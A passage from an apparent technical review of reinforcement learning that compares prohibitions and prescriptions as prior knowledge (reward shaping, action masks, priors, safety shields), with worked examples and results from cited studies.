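If final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In an episode that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. Either way, shaping changes the return by an amount that depends only on where the agent starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any shaping reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

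### Choosing the potential

The proof does not cover how quickly the agent learns. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. The best action then gets a shaped reward of zero and every worse action gets less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use estimates. Klassen describes one such potential for a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is roughly the number of steps still needed, and the potential is the negative of that number.

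In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose starting Q-values include the potential. The shaping is therefore a soft prescription, and its effect depends on the agent's own starting Q-values.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show how initial action values affect reward shaping. Suppose every action value starts at Q₀. After the agent first tries an action, that action's estimated value moves towards the shaped reward plus γQ₀, so it rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, this threshold is 0.05. A good move with a shaped reward of 0.03 therefore lowers the estimate, and the agent tries something else. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold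 is −0.05, so a bad move with a shaped reward of −0.03 raises the estimate and the agent repeats it.

Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state that does not end the episode. This shifts the reward of every ordinary step by the same amount, so the designer can choose a constant that cancels the threshold. In the example with Q₀ = 1, subtracting 1 from each potential adds 0.05 to each step. The good move now earns 0.08, which is above the threshold, and a bad move that earned −0.03 now earns 0.02, which is still below it.

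They tested this on a grid with three different starting values. When the only reward was at the goal, only the shift their formula predicted for each starting value led the agent to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of -1, the results were less reliable. With starting values of zero, the formula lowers the potentials by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for the last step of an episode, wherever the agent is and even if time has run out. This is a side effect of setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, as the proof requires. In some runs the agent learned the task very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a place where time had once run out.

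*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* gives another reason for modest expectations. The thesis measures the difficulty of a task by how much reward an agent can forgo in getting from one state to another, and finds that potential-based shaping changes this measure by at most a factor of two.

### Shaping with demonstrations and plans

Demonstrations can supply the potential. Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck into a slot with walls on three sides. The arm first practised pushing the puck to random points up to 10 centimetres away, which taught it to estimate how hard any nearby point is to reach. For each point on a demonstrated path, the method combines an estimate of how easily the arm can get the puck there from its current state with an estimate of how close the point is to the end of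 the path. The highest total is the potential of the current state.

With one demonstration and one starting area, agents that had this potential and kept the demonstration in their replay buffer succeeded in 99% of attempts on average, compared with 30% for agents that kept the demonstration but lacked the potential. Behaviour cloning reached 1% with one demonstration and 51% with a hundred. Some of the advantage must come from the practice stage, because it taught the arm short pushes that the other methods had to learn during the task.

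A potential can also be a weak guide, because the agent has to give back what it gains whenever it leaves a promising state. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) drops this requirement. The agent receives a rough plan as a sequence of states. It earns 1 for each step at the goal. Elsewhere it earns up to 0.5 per step, with more reward the closer it is to the plan and the further along it is.

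This reward can change the optimal policy, but an optimal agent still ends up in the same place if the discount factor γ is high enough. Waiting forever for Δ per step is worth Δ/(1 − γ). Going straight to the goal, arriving on step t and then earning 1 per step is worth at least γ^(t−1)/(1 − γ). Going to the goal is therefore sure to be better if γ^(t−1) is greater than Δ. With Δ = 0.5 and a goal ten steps away, γ has to be above about 0.93. A lower γ can be enough if the reward rises steadily along the plan. The argument also assumes that the agent keeps earning reward at the goal. On the lava grid, where the goal ends the episode, standing on the floor for 0.5 per step would be worth 5 and reaching the goal only 1.

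The guarantee is weaker, but the agents learned much faster. Schubert and colleagues had a simulated robot push a box across a table while random disturbances made it impossible to follow the plan exactly. Some of their 40 agents succeeded consistently after about 300 practice episodes, while none of the agents with potential-based shaping did so after 1,500. For a robot that only has to get the box to the right place, faster learning may well be worth a slightly roundabout route.

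### Teaching principles instead of rewards

Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, goes further and removes the task reward altogether. The method, prescriptive policy learning, starts from the complaint that a reward squeezes everything a designer knows into one number, which the agent then has to decode. The designer instead chooses a key quantity q that the agent's actions affect directly, such as its speed. A formula gives a reference value q̃(s) for that quantity in each state. The principle coefficient measures how far an action moves the quantity towards its reference:

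δ = ½(q̃(s) − q(s))² − ½(q̃(s) − q(s′))², averaged over the possible next states s′.

The policy update is an ordinary policy gradient with δ in place of the return. Actions with a high δ become more likely. The agent considers nothing beyond the next step, so any planning has to be in the reference already.

In one of Yang's tasks, an agent flies to the right through gaps in eight barriers and can thrust up, thrust down or do nothing. The reference speed is the vertical speed from which gentle braking would stop the agent level with the centre of the next gap. For an agent 0.05 units below that centre, it is 0.05 upwards. If the agent is not moving vertically and there is no wind, thrusting up gives it exactly that speed, so the coefficient δ for thrusting up is 0.00125, compared with 0 for doing nothing and −0.00375 for thrusting down. The designer has prescribed a speed and left the agent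 to learn which thrust produces it, which may be different in strong wind.

The other two tasks are standard tests. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must come to rest on a pad, and the references cover its descent, rotation and sideways speed. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target, and each joint has its own reference speed. Yang compared the method with PPO, DQN and SAC, three widely used algorithms that learn from reward, and with a version of PPO that received δ as its reward. Each figure in the table is the average final success rate over ten training runs.

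| Setting | Prescriptive policy learning | Best agent trained on the task reward | PPO with δ as its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers, moderate wind | 100% | 100% (PPO) | 99% |
| Lunar Lander, no wind | 100% | 98.8% (PPO) | 0.1% |
| Lunar Lander, wind | 84.6% | 81.2% (PPO) | 0% |
| Reacher, standard arm | 99.2% | 98.7% (SAC) | 0.9% |
| Reacher, gravity | 99.3% | 37.9% (SAC) | 0.6% |
| Reacher, gravity and disturbances | 95.2% | 9.8% (SAC) | 1.9% |

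The method also needed less experience. In Lunar Lander without wind, it reached a 90% success rate after about 20,000 steps, while PPO needed 520,000. On the standard Reacher arm, it needed 40,000 steps and SAC needed 165,000. In the barrier task, it needed about 4,000 steps and PPO had reached 90% by its first test at 10,000. PPO may have reached 90% sooner, because Yang tested it only every 10,000 steps there.

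The agents in the last column of the table had the same knowledge in the form of a reward and mostly learned nothing useful, probably for the same reason that the bicycle circled. The reference changes from state to state, so the coefficients do not telescope. An agent that maximises their sum can increase it by letting the reference move away and then catching up with it. Prescriptive policy learning avoids this because it never sums the coefficients over time.

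The comparison favors the new method on the standard arm, because the designer had in effect supplied a solution, while SAC had to find one. Yang also tried a simple controller that applies the Reacher references directly, without learning, and at its best setting it succeeded every time on that arm. The settings with gravity are better evidence, since the controller succeeded only 69% of the time there, or 59% with disturbances. None of the rival agents learned from demonstrations, so the results don't show whether principles work better than recorded expert demonstrations.

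### Whether the teacher sets the limit

An agent that only copies its teacher is unlikely to do better than its teacher. In the Atari experiments of Hester and colleagues, the agents trained only by cloning scored below the human player in every game. On the lava grid, an agent that clones a recording of the seven-move detour cannot discover the five-move route.

Agents that keep learning from reward can outperform their teachers. The Atari agent that kept its demonstrations in the replay buffer beat the best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games, including *Breakout* and *Pong*, where the human player was weak. In some of the 28 games where it didn't, the demonstrations may have held it back, since the margin loss keeps pulling it towards the human's choices throughout training. Others were probably just hard, because the agent without demonstrations also played far worse than the human in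 some games.

Potential-based shaping does not bias the final policy in this way. Even if the designer builds a potential from the seven-move detour, the five-move route still ranks first. Similarly, the puck-pushing arm's demonstrations took about 100 steps, but the agents that learned from them finished in about 30. Koprulu and colleagues also vary how closely the agent follows the potential. In some of their runs, the discount factor starts at zero, so the agent goes wherever the potential rises, and then increases until the task's own reward determines which actions are best.

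Prescriptive policy learning is a harder case, because its agent never sees a reward. The agent still did much better than the controller built from the same references, with 95.2% against 59% on the arm with gravity and disturbances, because it had to learn how much force each speed required. But it can't find out that a reference is wrong. In Lunar Lander with wind, about half of its failures were landers still in the air when time ran out. The references make the lander hold back its descent until it is above the pad, and the training didn't penalize running out of time.

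## The case for revisable knowledge, and what wrong knowledge does to the final policy

The third view starts from cases like Yang's lander, which cannot correct a wrong reference speed. Designers make mistakes about both what to forbid and what to recommend, so supporters of this view care less about whether knowledge is a prohibition or a prescription (its sign) than about whether learning can override it (its strength). A hard mistake of either sign can permanently limit the final policy. Experience can correct a soft mistake, but sometimes so slowly that soft knowledge works like hard knowledge in practice. The sign of the mistake affects how long the correction takes.

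### What a wrong mask costs

Stappert and colleagues measured how much a wrong mask harms performance in their stock-keeping task. Each unit in storage costs 1 per time step, and each lost sale costs either 1 or 4. The restocking formula behind their masks orders enough to bring the stock, including deliveries on the way, up to a fixed level. This formula approaches the optimal policy only as lost sales become extremely expensive. Besides the mask that keeps orders within ten units of the formula's amount, they tried one that blocks any order below that amount.

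When a lost sale cost 1 and delivery times were random, agents without a mask ran the inventory at an average cost of 3.27 per step. The two masks raised this by 9% and 16%, to 3.56 and 3.79. When a lost sale cost 4, the masks lowered the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93 and 8.11. The results with fixed delivery times followed the same pattern.

A hard mask helped when a lost sale costs 4, even though the formula is still only approximate there. An agent without a mask may not find the best policy either, at least not in the million training steps these agents had. A wrong mask lowers the final result only if the agent would have done better without it.

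The same researchers' paint shop is another example. Cars arrive in random colours, and the agent uses storage lanes to reorder them so that the shop changes colour as rarely as possible. Three of the four masks exclude impossible moves or enforce provably optimal ones. The fourth forces the agent to store a car behind another of the same colour whenever it can, a rule nobody has proved optimal. With the largest storage area, agents with all four masks still needed only about half as many colour changes as agents with none.

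Designers cannot easily predict which of these cases a new mask will resemble. Zabounidis and colleagues note that existing methods for eliminating actions do not quantify the harm caused by mask errors. Abel and colleagues' pruning rule limits the loss to 4β per decision, but only if the designer knows how large the errors can be.

### Two arms and a wrong belief

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or "arms". Arm X pays out on 60% of pulls and arm Y on 50%, and each payout is worth 1. The agent knows what Y pays. Its designer wrongly thinks that X is bad, and expresses this as a soft prohibition by starting X's record with 100 imaginary failures. After n real pulls, the agent's estimate for X is, on average,

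0.6n/(100 + n).

This exceeds 0.5 only after 500 pulls. The agent pulls the arm with the higher estimate, except that on 5% of steps it picks an arm at random. Half of those random picks fall on X, so the agent pulls X on 2.5% of steps and needs about 20,000 steps to reach 500 pulls.

Now reverse the mistake. The agent knows that X pays 0.6, but the designer wrongly recommends Y and starts its record with 100 imaginary successes. The agent's estimate for Y after n pulls is

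(100 + 0.5n)/(100 + n),

which falls below 0.6 after 400 pulls. The agent pulls Y on 97.5% of steps, so it drops Y after about 410 steps.

The wrong prohibition and the wrong prescription are equally strong, at 100 imaginary results each, but the agent loses about 1,950 in payouts before it switches under the prohibition and 40 under the prescription. Nearly all of the difference comes from how often the agent pulls the arm it is wrong about. It pulls a wrongly prescribed arm at almost every step, collecting evidence against the prescription each time, but it rarely pulls a wrongly prohibited one. Without random exploration, it would never correct the soft prohibition, which would then be as permanent as a mask.

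The agent also takes longer to switch to X when the prior is larger. Each imaginary failure adds five to the number of times the agent must pull X before it switches. With 10 imaginary failures, the agent switches after about 2,000 steps, and with 10,000 it switches after two million. If training stops after one million steps, the agent with 10,000 imaginary failures ends up with the same policy as if the designer had removed X, apart from the occasional random pull.

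*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) studies the general form of this asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect. When learners avoid whatever has gone badly, they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. The bias can arise even if they only sample less after bad results. In one of the paper's examples, a learner draws two payoffs from a source with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. A first average of +1 then shrinks to an expected 1/6, because ten new payoffs dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and about 59% are below zero.

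Updating by Bayes' rule does not entirely remove the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average, but that most of these learners end up too pessimistic if payoffs are normally distributed and they sample more after a good start. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows, but this happens slowly for an agent that samples an arm on one step in forty.

### When experience does not correct a prescription

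In the two-arm example, the number of steps the agent needs depends on which estimate the designer gets wrong, not on whether the instruction is worded as a prohibition or a prescription. With only two arms, "do not pull X" and "pull Y" are the same instruction, and if the designer implements "pull Y" by lowering the estimate for X, the agent again needs 20,000 steps. The example therefore does not show that designers should prefer prescriptions whenever they are unsure.

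The quick correction also requires a good estimate of the alternative. If the agent believed that X yielded only 0.4, it would learn that Y yields 0.5 and keep pulling Y. The correction requires a reward too, and an agent trained purely by cloning receives none, so it corrects neither a wrong prohibition nor a wrong prescription. When the prescription is itself a reward, as with the bicycle that rode in circles, more practice can entrench the mistake.

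A prescription can also do harm while the agent is learning. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the harmless-looking advice "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning markedly worse. In a simple environment without threats, agents with only shaped rewards or only the prior advice scored three rules out of three for the faithfulness of the learned policy, while agents with both scored two. The paper concludes that it is better to give advice when the agent needs it. In a block-stacking task, an agent that asked an expert for help in states where its policy was most uncertain earned consistently higher rewards than an agent without advice.

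Another remedy is to withdraw a prescription as the agent improves. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an imperfect expert, whose share of control falls to zero once the agent performs as well as the expert.

### Setting strength separately from sign

A designer can also state how unsure they are. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, let an adviser mark a state as good or bad and attach a degree of certainty. In their example, a vehicle crosses a frozen lake, and an adviser can warn it about a hole or point it to a square that every safe route crosses. The adviser may be more certain about nearby squares than distant ones.

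The method represents an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A fourth number, a, is the probability the adviser would assign without any evidence. The opinion translates into the probability

P = b + a × u.

With four possible moves and no other information, a is 0.25. The formula then gives the following probabilities for a move.

| Advice | Certain (u = 0) | Fairly sure (u = 0.2) | Unsure (u = 0.8) |
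|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid this move | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Take this move | 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The rows differ in sign and the columns in strength. An agent still occasionally tries a move with a probability of 0.05, but never one with a probability of zero. Dagenais and David found that even uncertain advice substantially improved learning. They argue that an uncertain opinion early in training can be worth more than a certain one later.

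Another approach is to learn which actions a mask should exclude. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies a model in which every attempted action reveals a score that determines whether the action was valid. Its algorithms learn the mask while searching for the best policy. This avoids the problem of the neglected arm, because the agent tries actions to find out about them. The approach suits tasks in which an invalid attempt does little damage.

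### A prohibition as an infinitely strong prior

When a single violation can be disastrous, a designer may not want the agent to experiment at all. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this choice by treating a prohibition as the limit of an increasingly strong prior.

Their model follows a population of copies of one AI agent. Each copy must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, for example between sending a document and withholding it. In each generation, all copies face the same situation, and people reward one of the two actions. The copies that took the rewarded action each produce the same number of new copies, and the others produce none.

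The agent learns by counting, much like the agent with the two arms. It starts with α imaginary cases in which people rewarded the task and β in which they rewarded the rule. After n real cases, of which k rewarded the task, the share of copies that break the rule is

(α + k)/(α + β + n).

With a uniform prior (α = β = 1), the agent initially breaks the rule half the time. With a Beta(1, 10⁴) prior (α = 1, β = 10,000), it initially breaks the rule about once in 10,000 cases. As β grows without limit, this rate falls to zero and stays there whatever happens, so the rule becomes a prohibition.

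This learner has an advantage over the agent with the two arms because it records the action people rewarded in each case, even if no copy took that action. A strong prior therefore slows its learning but doesn't hide any evidence.

Suppose first that the rule is right and people never reward breaking it. Brennan and colleagues count violations over 139 exposures, about the number that each situation gets in their simulations. Under the uniform prior, a single copy is expected to break the rule

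1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/140 = 4.5 times.

Under Beta(1, 10⁴), every term in the sum is about 1/10,000, so the total is only 0.014. Under the prohibition, it is zero.

Suppose the rule is wrong 5% of the time. Under the prohibition, every copy follows the rule, so the first exception eliminates the whole population. This happens after 1/0.05 = 20 exposures on average.

The learners do better in theory, because an infinitely large population always includes some copies that break the rule and survive. A real deployment has a limited number of copies, so Brennan and colleagues also consider a population of 100, which an operator restores to 100 after each case. An exception eliminates the whole population if every copy follows the rule. Once an agent has learned to break the rule 5% of the time, the chance that all 100 copies follow it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But an agent with a Beta(1, 10⁴)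 prior breaks the rule only 0.06% of the time, even after 100 cases that include five exceptions, so the next exception has about a 94% chance of eliminating all 100 copies.

The table shows both situations over 139 exposures. In the third column, a single violation by any copy ends the deployment, as might happen if a regulator stepped in.

| Prior | Rule right: expected violations per copy | Rule right: 100 copies never violate it | Rule wrong 5% of the time: 100 copies survive |
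|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.5 | under 0.0001 | 0.92 |
| Beta(1, 10²) | 0.87 | under 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| Beta(1, 10⁴) | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Beta(1, 10⁶) | 0.00014 | 0.986 | 0.001 |
| Prohibition | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 99% sure that the rule has no exceptions | 0.010 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% sure that the rule has no exceptions | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.005 |

No prior does well in both situations. The last two rows come closest to a rule that is strict until proven wrong. The agent assigns a 99% or 99.9% probability to the rule having no exceptions and otherwise has a uniform prior. A single exception disproves the strict hypothesis, and the agent then learns as quickly as under the uniform prior. Its expected number of violations stays below about 0.01, or 0.001, however long it runs. But the first exception eliminates 100 copies with at least 96% probability, so the agent seldom gets to use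 what it has learned.

The model also gives an argument against revisable knowledge, because an agent that can unlearn a wrong rule can also unlearn a right one if later experience is misleading. Suppose people reward the agent for following a rule in 100 cases, and it then trains in a test environment that rewards only task completion. Under the uniform prior, the agent breaks the rule more often than not after another 100 cases, and its first violation probably comes within 12 cases. Under Beta(1, 10⁴), these figures are about 10,100 and 119 cases. A prohibition holds no matter how many such cases the agent sees.

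### How much depends on all-or-nothing selection

The elimination of the prohibition comes from an extreme assumption, that a copy that refuses a rewarded task leaves no successors, however well it did before. In most reinforcement learning, an agent that wrongly refuses an action loses some reward and carries on, so the result is a weaker argument for learning than it looks.

Brennan and colleagues relax the assumption in an appendix. Suppose a copy that wrongly refuses still produces a fraction r of the usual number of new copies, while one that wrongly breaks the rule produces none. If people reward breaking the rule with probability p, then under their formula constant refusal is the fastest-growing policy whenever p is no greater than r. For a rule that is wrong 5% of the time, the prohibition that was certain to die out under the original assumption becomes the best policy once r reaches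 5%.

The result also depends on all copies facing the same case. If each copy served a different user, and the users judged independently, a rule that is right 95% of the time would be worth following every time. The exceptions would then eliminate a few copies in each generation, but never all of them at once.

With the milder form of selection, the agent can also be both strict and open to revision. It estimates p from experience and follows the rule without exception as long as the estimate stays below the threshold. If enough evidence pushes the estimate above the threshold, it starts to break the rule. This requires the agent to learn about exceptions while still following the rule, which the agent with the two arms could not do.

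Brennan and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on how sure the designer is and how much damage a violation does. They recommend a prohibition where the designer is certain, and otherwise a prior whose strength matches the designer's confidence. If a single violation would end the deployment and the designer is unsure of the rule, neither option guarantees survival. The numbers in the table should not guide the choice of prior outside this model. But the conflict between preventing violations and correcting wrong knowledge quickly does not depend on elimination, since it also appeared in the arm with 10,000 imaginary failures.

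### Shields that change with the data

A shield depends on an accurate model of the environment, so shielding is a natural place to try revisable prohibitions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows which states an action can lead to but not how likely each one is. The method counts how often each outcome occurs during training, estimates the probabilities from those counts and recalculates the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes.

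The risk estimates are ranges. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the designer accepts at most 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end of the range and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and permits it. As data accumulate, the range narrows and the two shields eventually make the same decision.

By default, the researchers used a robust shield that limited the risk over the next 100 steps to 5%. They tested it in five simulated environments, with 100 runs for each setting. In most environments, agents with this shield had about as many accidents during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

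The final policies varied more. In one environment, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier. Without a shield, agents earned a reward of 30.4 but had an accident in 99% of episodes. With a shield based on the true probabilities, they earned 19.9 and had accidents in 4.5%. With the adaptive shield, they were about as safe but earned only 8.3. Not knowing the probabilities reduced their reward by more than half.

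Tests of exploration help explain such losses. In an environment where an ant has to get past a predator, the researchers mapped how often agents visited each square. Agents whose adaptive shields used a range for each probability reached the goal along a few narrow paths. Agents with no shield, or with a shield based on the true probabilities, explored more freely around their routes. When the adaptive shield used a single best guess for each probability, the agent hardly left the starting area.

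The shield cannot distinguish actions known to be dangerous from those the agent has rarely tried. The method therefore lets the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, which allows the shield's mistakes to be corrected. When exploration was instead limited to permitted actions, agents eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. This kept them from finding better routes in the predator and gravity environments, though it made no significant difference to the reward in some others. Ignoring the shield causes some accidents during training but can lead to a better final policy.

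A robust shield was not always the safest choice either. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The ranges along that route narrowed, so it looked safer than routes the agent had seldom tried. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even where a safer one might have existed. This is the hot stove effect again, but with estimates of risk instead of reward. An optimistic shield let agents try more alternatives.

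More frequent revision did not reliably help. In the gravity environment, recalculating the shield every 250 episodes gave a final reward of −2.3. Recalculating it every 2,000 gave 12.9, but accidents rose from 0% to 8.2% of episodes. In an environment with sinkholes, agents did best with updates every 500 episodes. The method also cannot correct some mistakes, such as a shield that doesn't look far enough ahead, because the designer sets that distance and the method does not revise it from data. In another task, the agent picks between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the more rewarding road and had accidents in 40% of episodes. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road.

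### Shields that allow for error from the start

A designer can also collect data first and build a shield that stays safe even if the estimates are wrong. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample each action in each state many times in a simulator. They then calculate a range for every transition probability, with 95% confidence that all the ranges contain the true values. The shield permits exactly those policies that meet the safety requirement under the worst probabilities in the ranges. Like the earlier shield that adds a risk level to the agent's state, it limits the total risk.

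The ranges are Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound an unknown probability. If an action causes no accident in n trials, the upper end of the range is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/n),

where τ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong. With τ = 0.05, ten trials without an accident leave open a risk of up to 31%. The action needs 72 such trials before the upper end drops below 5%. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, the designer has to divide the 5% chance of error among all of them, and the number rises to 207.

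With too little data, the ranges are so wide that even the most cautious policy might break the safety requirement, and no shield can meet it. In a version of *Pacman* with slippery movement, this prevented the researchers from evaluating their method at small sample sizes. With somewhat more data, a shield existed but was very strict, and the agents earned less reward than they could have. As the number of samples grew towards 20,000 per action and state, the shield became less strict, and the rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

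The researchers also built shields from single best estimates, with no allowance for error. These agents often earned high rewards with little data but frequently missed the safety requirement. The robust shields met it wherever the researchers could construct them. Each safety figure comes from only three runs of 15 test episodes each, so the proof that the robust shield is safe whenever the ranges are right is stronger evidence than the measurements.

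The proof doesn't make the data any easier to collect. The samples came from a simulator, where accidents do no harm. Without a simulator, someone would have to try a doubtful action dozens or hundreds of times before the shield could permit it.

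## Which form saves more experience, and what each does to exploration

Designers give an agent prior knowledge largely to save it trials. How many trials a prohibition or prescription saves depends mostly on how many states it covers. The two forms also lead the agent to explore different places in its remaining trials.

### Counting episodes in a corridor

In the ten-move task described earlier, only one of the four actions at each step is right, and the reward comes only after the tenth right move. A mistake ends the episode, so an agent that chooses at random needs 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, episodes on average to reach the reward once.

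| Advice | Separate pieces of advice | Average episodes until the first success | Episodes that reach step six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,024 |
| One wrong action forbidden at each step | 10 | 59,049 | 1 in 243 |
| Two wrong actions forbidden at each step | 20 | 1,024 | 1 in 32 |
| First five steps demonstrated | 5 | 1,024 | all |

Each prescription divides the number of episodes by 4. The first ban at a step divides it by only 4/3, the second by 3/2 and the third by 2. Five prescriptions therefore save as much as twenty bans spread evenly along the corridor. Bans save more if the designer concentrates them. Twenty bans placed three at each of six steps and two at a seventh leave only 2 × 4³ = 128 episodes. But the designer then knows the right action at six steps and could prescribe it instead.

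The demonstration and the twenty evenly spread bans save the same number of episodes but give the agent different experience. With the demonstration, the agent reaches the sixth step every time. It makes all its mistakes in the second half of the corridor and never tries an alternative in the first half. With the bans, it reaches the sixth step in one episode out of 32, and half of its episodes end at the first step.

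These numbers are for an agent that learns nothing from failure. Suppose instead that each mistake carries a penalty of 1, and that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action at every step, starting at zero. If it always picks an action with the highest estimate, it never repeats a mistake. The corridor contains only 30 wrong actions, so the agent succeeds after at most 30 failures. Although the penalty contains no information about any particular step, it applies at all ten.

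### One rule for many states

A hard prohibition can also save more experience by covering many states. If "down" is wrong at every step of a ten-step corridor, the single rule "never go down" replaces ten separate bans. Over a corridor of L steps, the rule divides the number of episodes needed by (4/3)^L. From 25 steps on, this exceeds the factor of 1,024 that an agent gains from a five-step demonstration. But at 25 steps the agent would still need about 850 billion episodes, so even the larger saving is far from enough.

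A general prescription such as "always go right" would give the correct action at every step of the corridor if it were true, but general prescriptions are true less often than general prohibitions. If the right action at each of ten steps is equally likely to be any of the four, about 22% of corridors have an action that is never right, while only one in 262,144 has an action that is always right. Both kinds of rule hold more often in real tasks, which have more structure.

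In the taxi task of Abel and colleagues, set on a grid of 100 cells, one general ban rules out most combinations of taxi and passenger positions. If the taxi can drop its passenger anywhere, the passenger may be in any cell or in the taxi, which gives 100 × 101 = 10,100 combinations. Banning drop-offs anywhere but the destination leaves about 200, because the passenger is either still waiting at the starting point or riding in the taxi. The ban raised the total reward of a standard Q-learning agent, and it helped R-MAX even more. R-MAX explores by assuming that anything untried gives the maximum reward, and with the ban it effectively solved the task after a few episodes. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) builds shields from the same idea, using a framework that researchers originally designed to speed up training by cutting off whole regions of the state space.

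In one task from Stappert and colleagues, a general ban decided whether the agent learned anything. The agent manages a company's electricity use over a day of 96 quarter-hour periods. It has to keep the load below 1.24 all day and may switch off the air conditioning at most three times. Its only reward is 1 or −1 at the end of the day. The mask forbids switching off the air conditioning whenever the forecast load is below a threshold. The table gives the share of days on which the trained agent kept the load below the limit.

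| Lowest forecast at which the agent may switch off | Perfect forecasts | Typical forecast error of 0.1 | Typical forecast error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 46% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 74% | 17% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 85% | 34% |

An untrained agent that switches off half the time uses up its three chances in six periods on average, or the first hour and a half of the day. It has none left when the load peaks, so every day ends with a reward of −1 and the agent has nothing to learn from. Thresholds up to 0.6 achieved nothing because a ban that weak doesn't change this. The strictest mask is close to a prescription, since it leaves only the few periods in which switching off is likely to help. Each percentage comes from 100 test days with a single trained policy, so retraining could change the exact figures.

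### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

The penalty in the corridor worked very well, but penalties have worked badly with neural networks. In 2020, Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a simple real-time strategy game. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time a worker harvested a resource or brought one back to base. To give an order, the agent first had to choose a map cell that contained one of its units. It usually had two units, so a smaller share of the cells were valid choices on larger maps.

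The researchers trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps, four times per setting. For some agents, a mask removed invalid choices of units and of attack targets. Other agents could make invalid choices but received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action.

| Map | Chance of choosing a valid unit at random | Final return with a mask | Steps before masked agents reached a return of 40 | Final return with penalties |
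|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40 | 43,000 | 0 to 40 |
| 10×10 | 2% | 40 | 56,000 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 40 | 57,000 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 24×24 | 0.3% | 40 | 92,000 | 0 to 0.5 |

Agents without a mask struggled partly because they had trouble finding any reward. On the 10×10 map, they needed between 8,000 and 17,000 steps to receive their first reward, while masked agents needed about 250. But on the 16×16 map, they found a reward after about 2,000 steps and still ended with a return of 1 or less.

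On the two middle-sized maps, agents with any penalty above zero had almost completely stopped choosing invalid units by the end of training, but they had not learned to harvest. The largest penalty gave the worst results across maps, and Huang and Ontañón suggest that it discouraged exploration.

Their "naive" mask, which stops agents from taking invalid actions but still includes those actions in the updates, helps to separate two benefits of masking. Agents with the naive mask found their first reward about as quickly as properly masked agents. On the largest map, however, they took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, while properly masked agents took 18%. The early rewards seem to come from preventing invalid actions during exploration, and much of the later speed seems to come from also excluding them from the updates.

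### How a penalty spreads

The agent in the corridor kept a separate estimate for each step, so a penalty at one step had no effect at another. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so a penalty in one state can affect others. This is why the agent that Zabounidis and colleagues describe has already learned not to "descend" when it first reaches the staircase.

In their bound of e^(−K)/n for n actions, K adds up one term for every update before the agent first reaches the state where it needs the suppressed action. Each term is

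η × average over visited states of [π(a|s) × |A(s,a)| × overlap(s,s*)].

Here η is the learning rate, π(a|s) is the probability of the invalid action a in the visited state s, and |A(s,a)| is how much worse that action is than the policy's average. The overlap measures how similar the network's features are in s and in s*, the state where the action is valid. The bound requires the average overlap to be positive.

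A penalty makes the invalid action worse, so it increases |A(s,a)| and speeds up the suppression. This may be why the largest penalty did so badly in the strategy game. In that game, a cell is a valid choice only while a unit stands in it, so by the time the agent's worker reaches a cell, the agent has usually received many penalties for choosing it.

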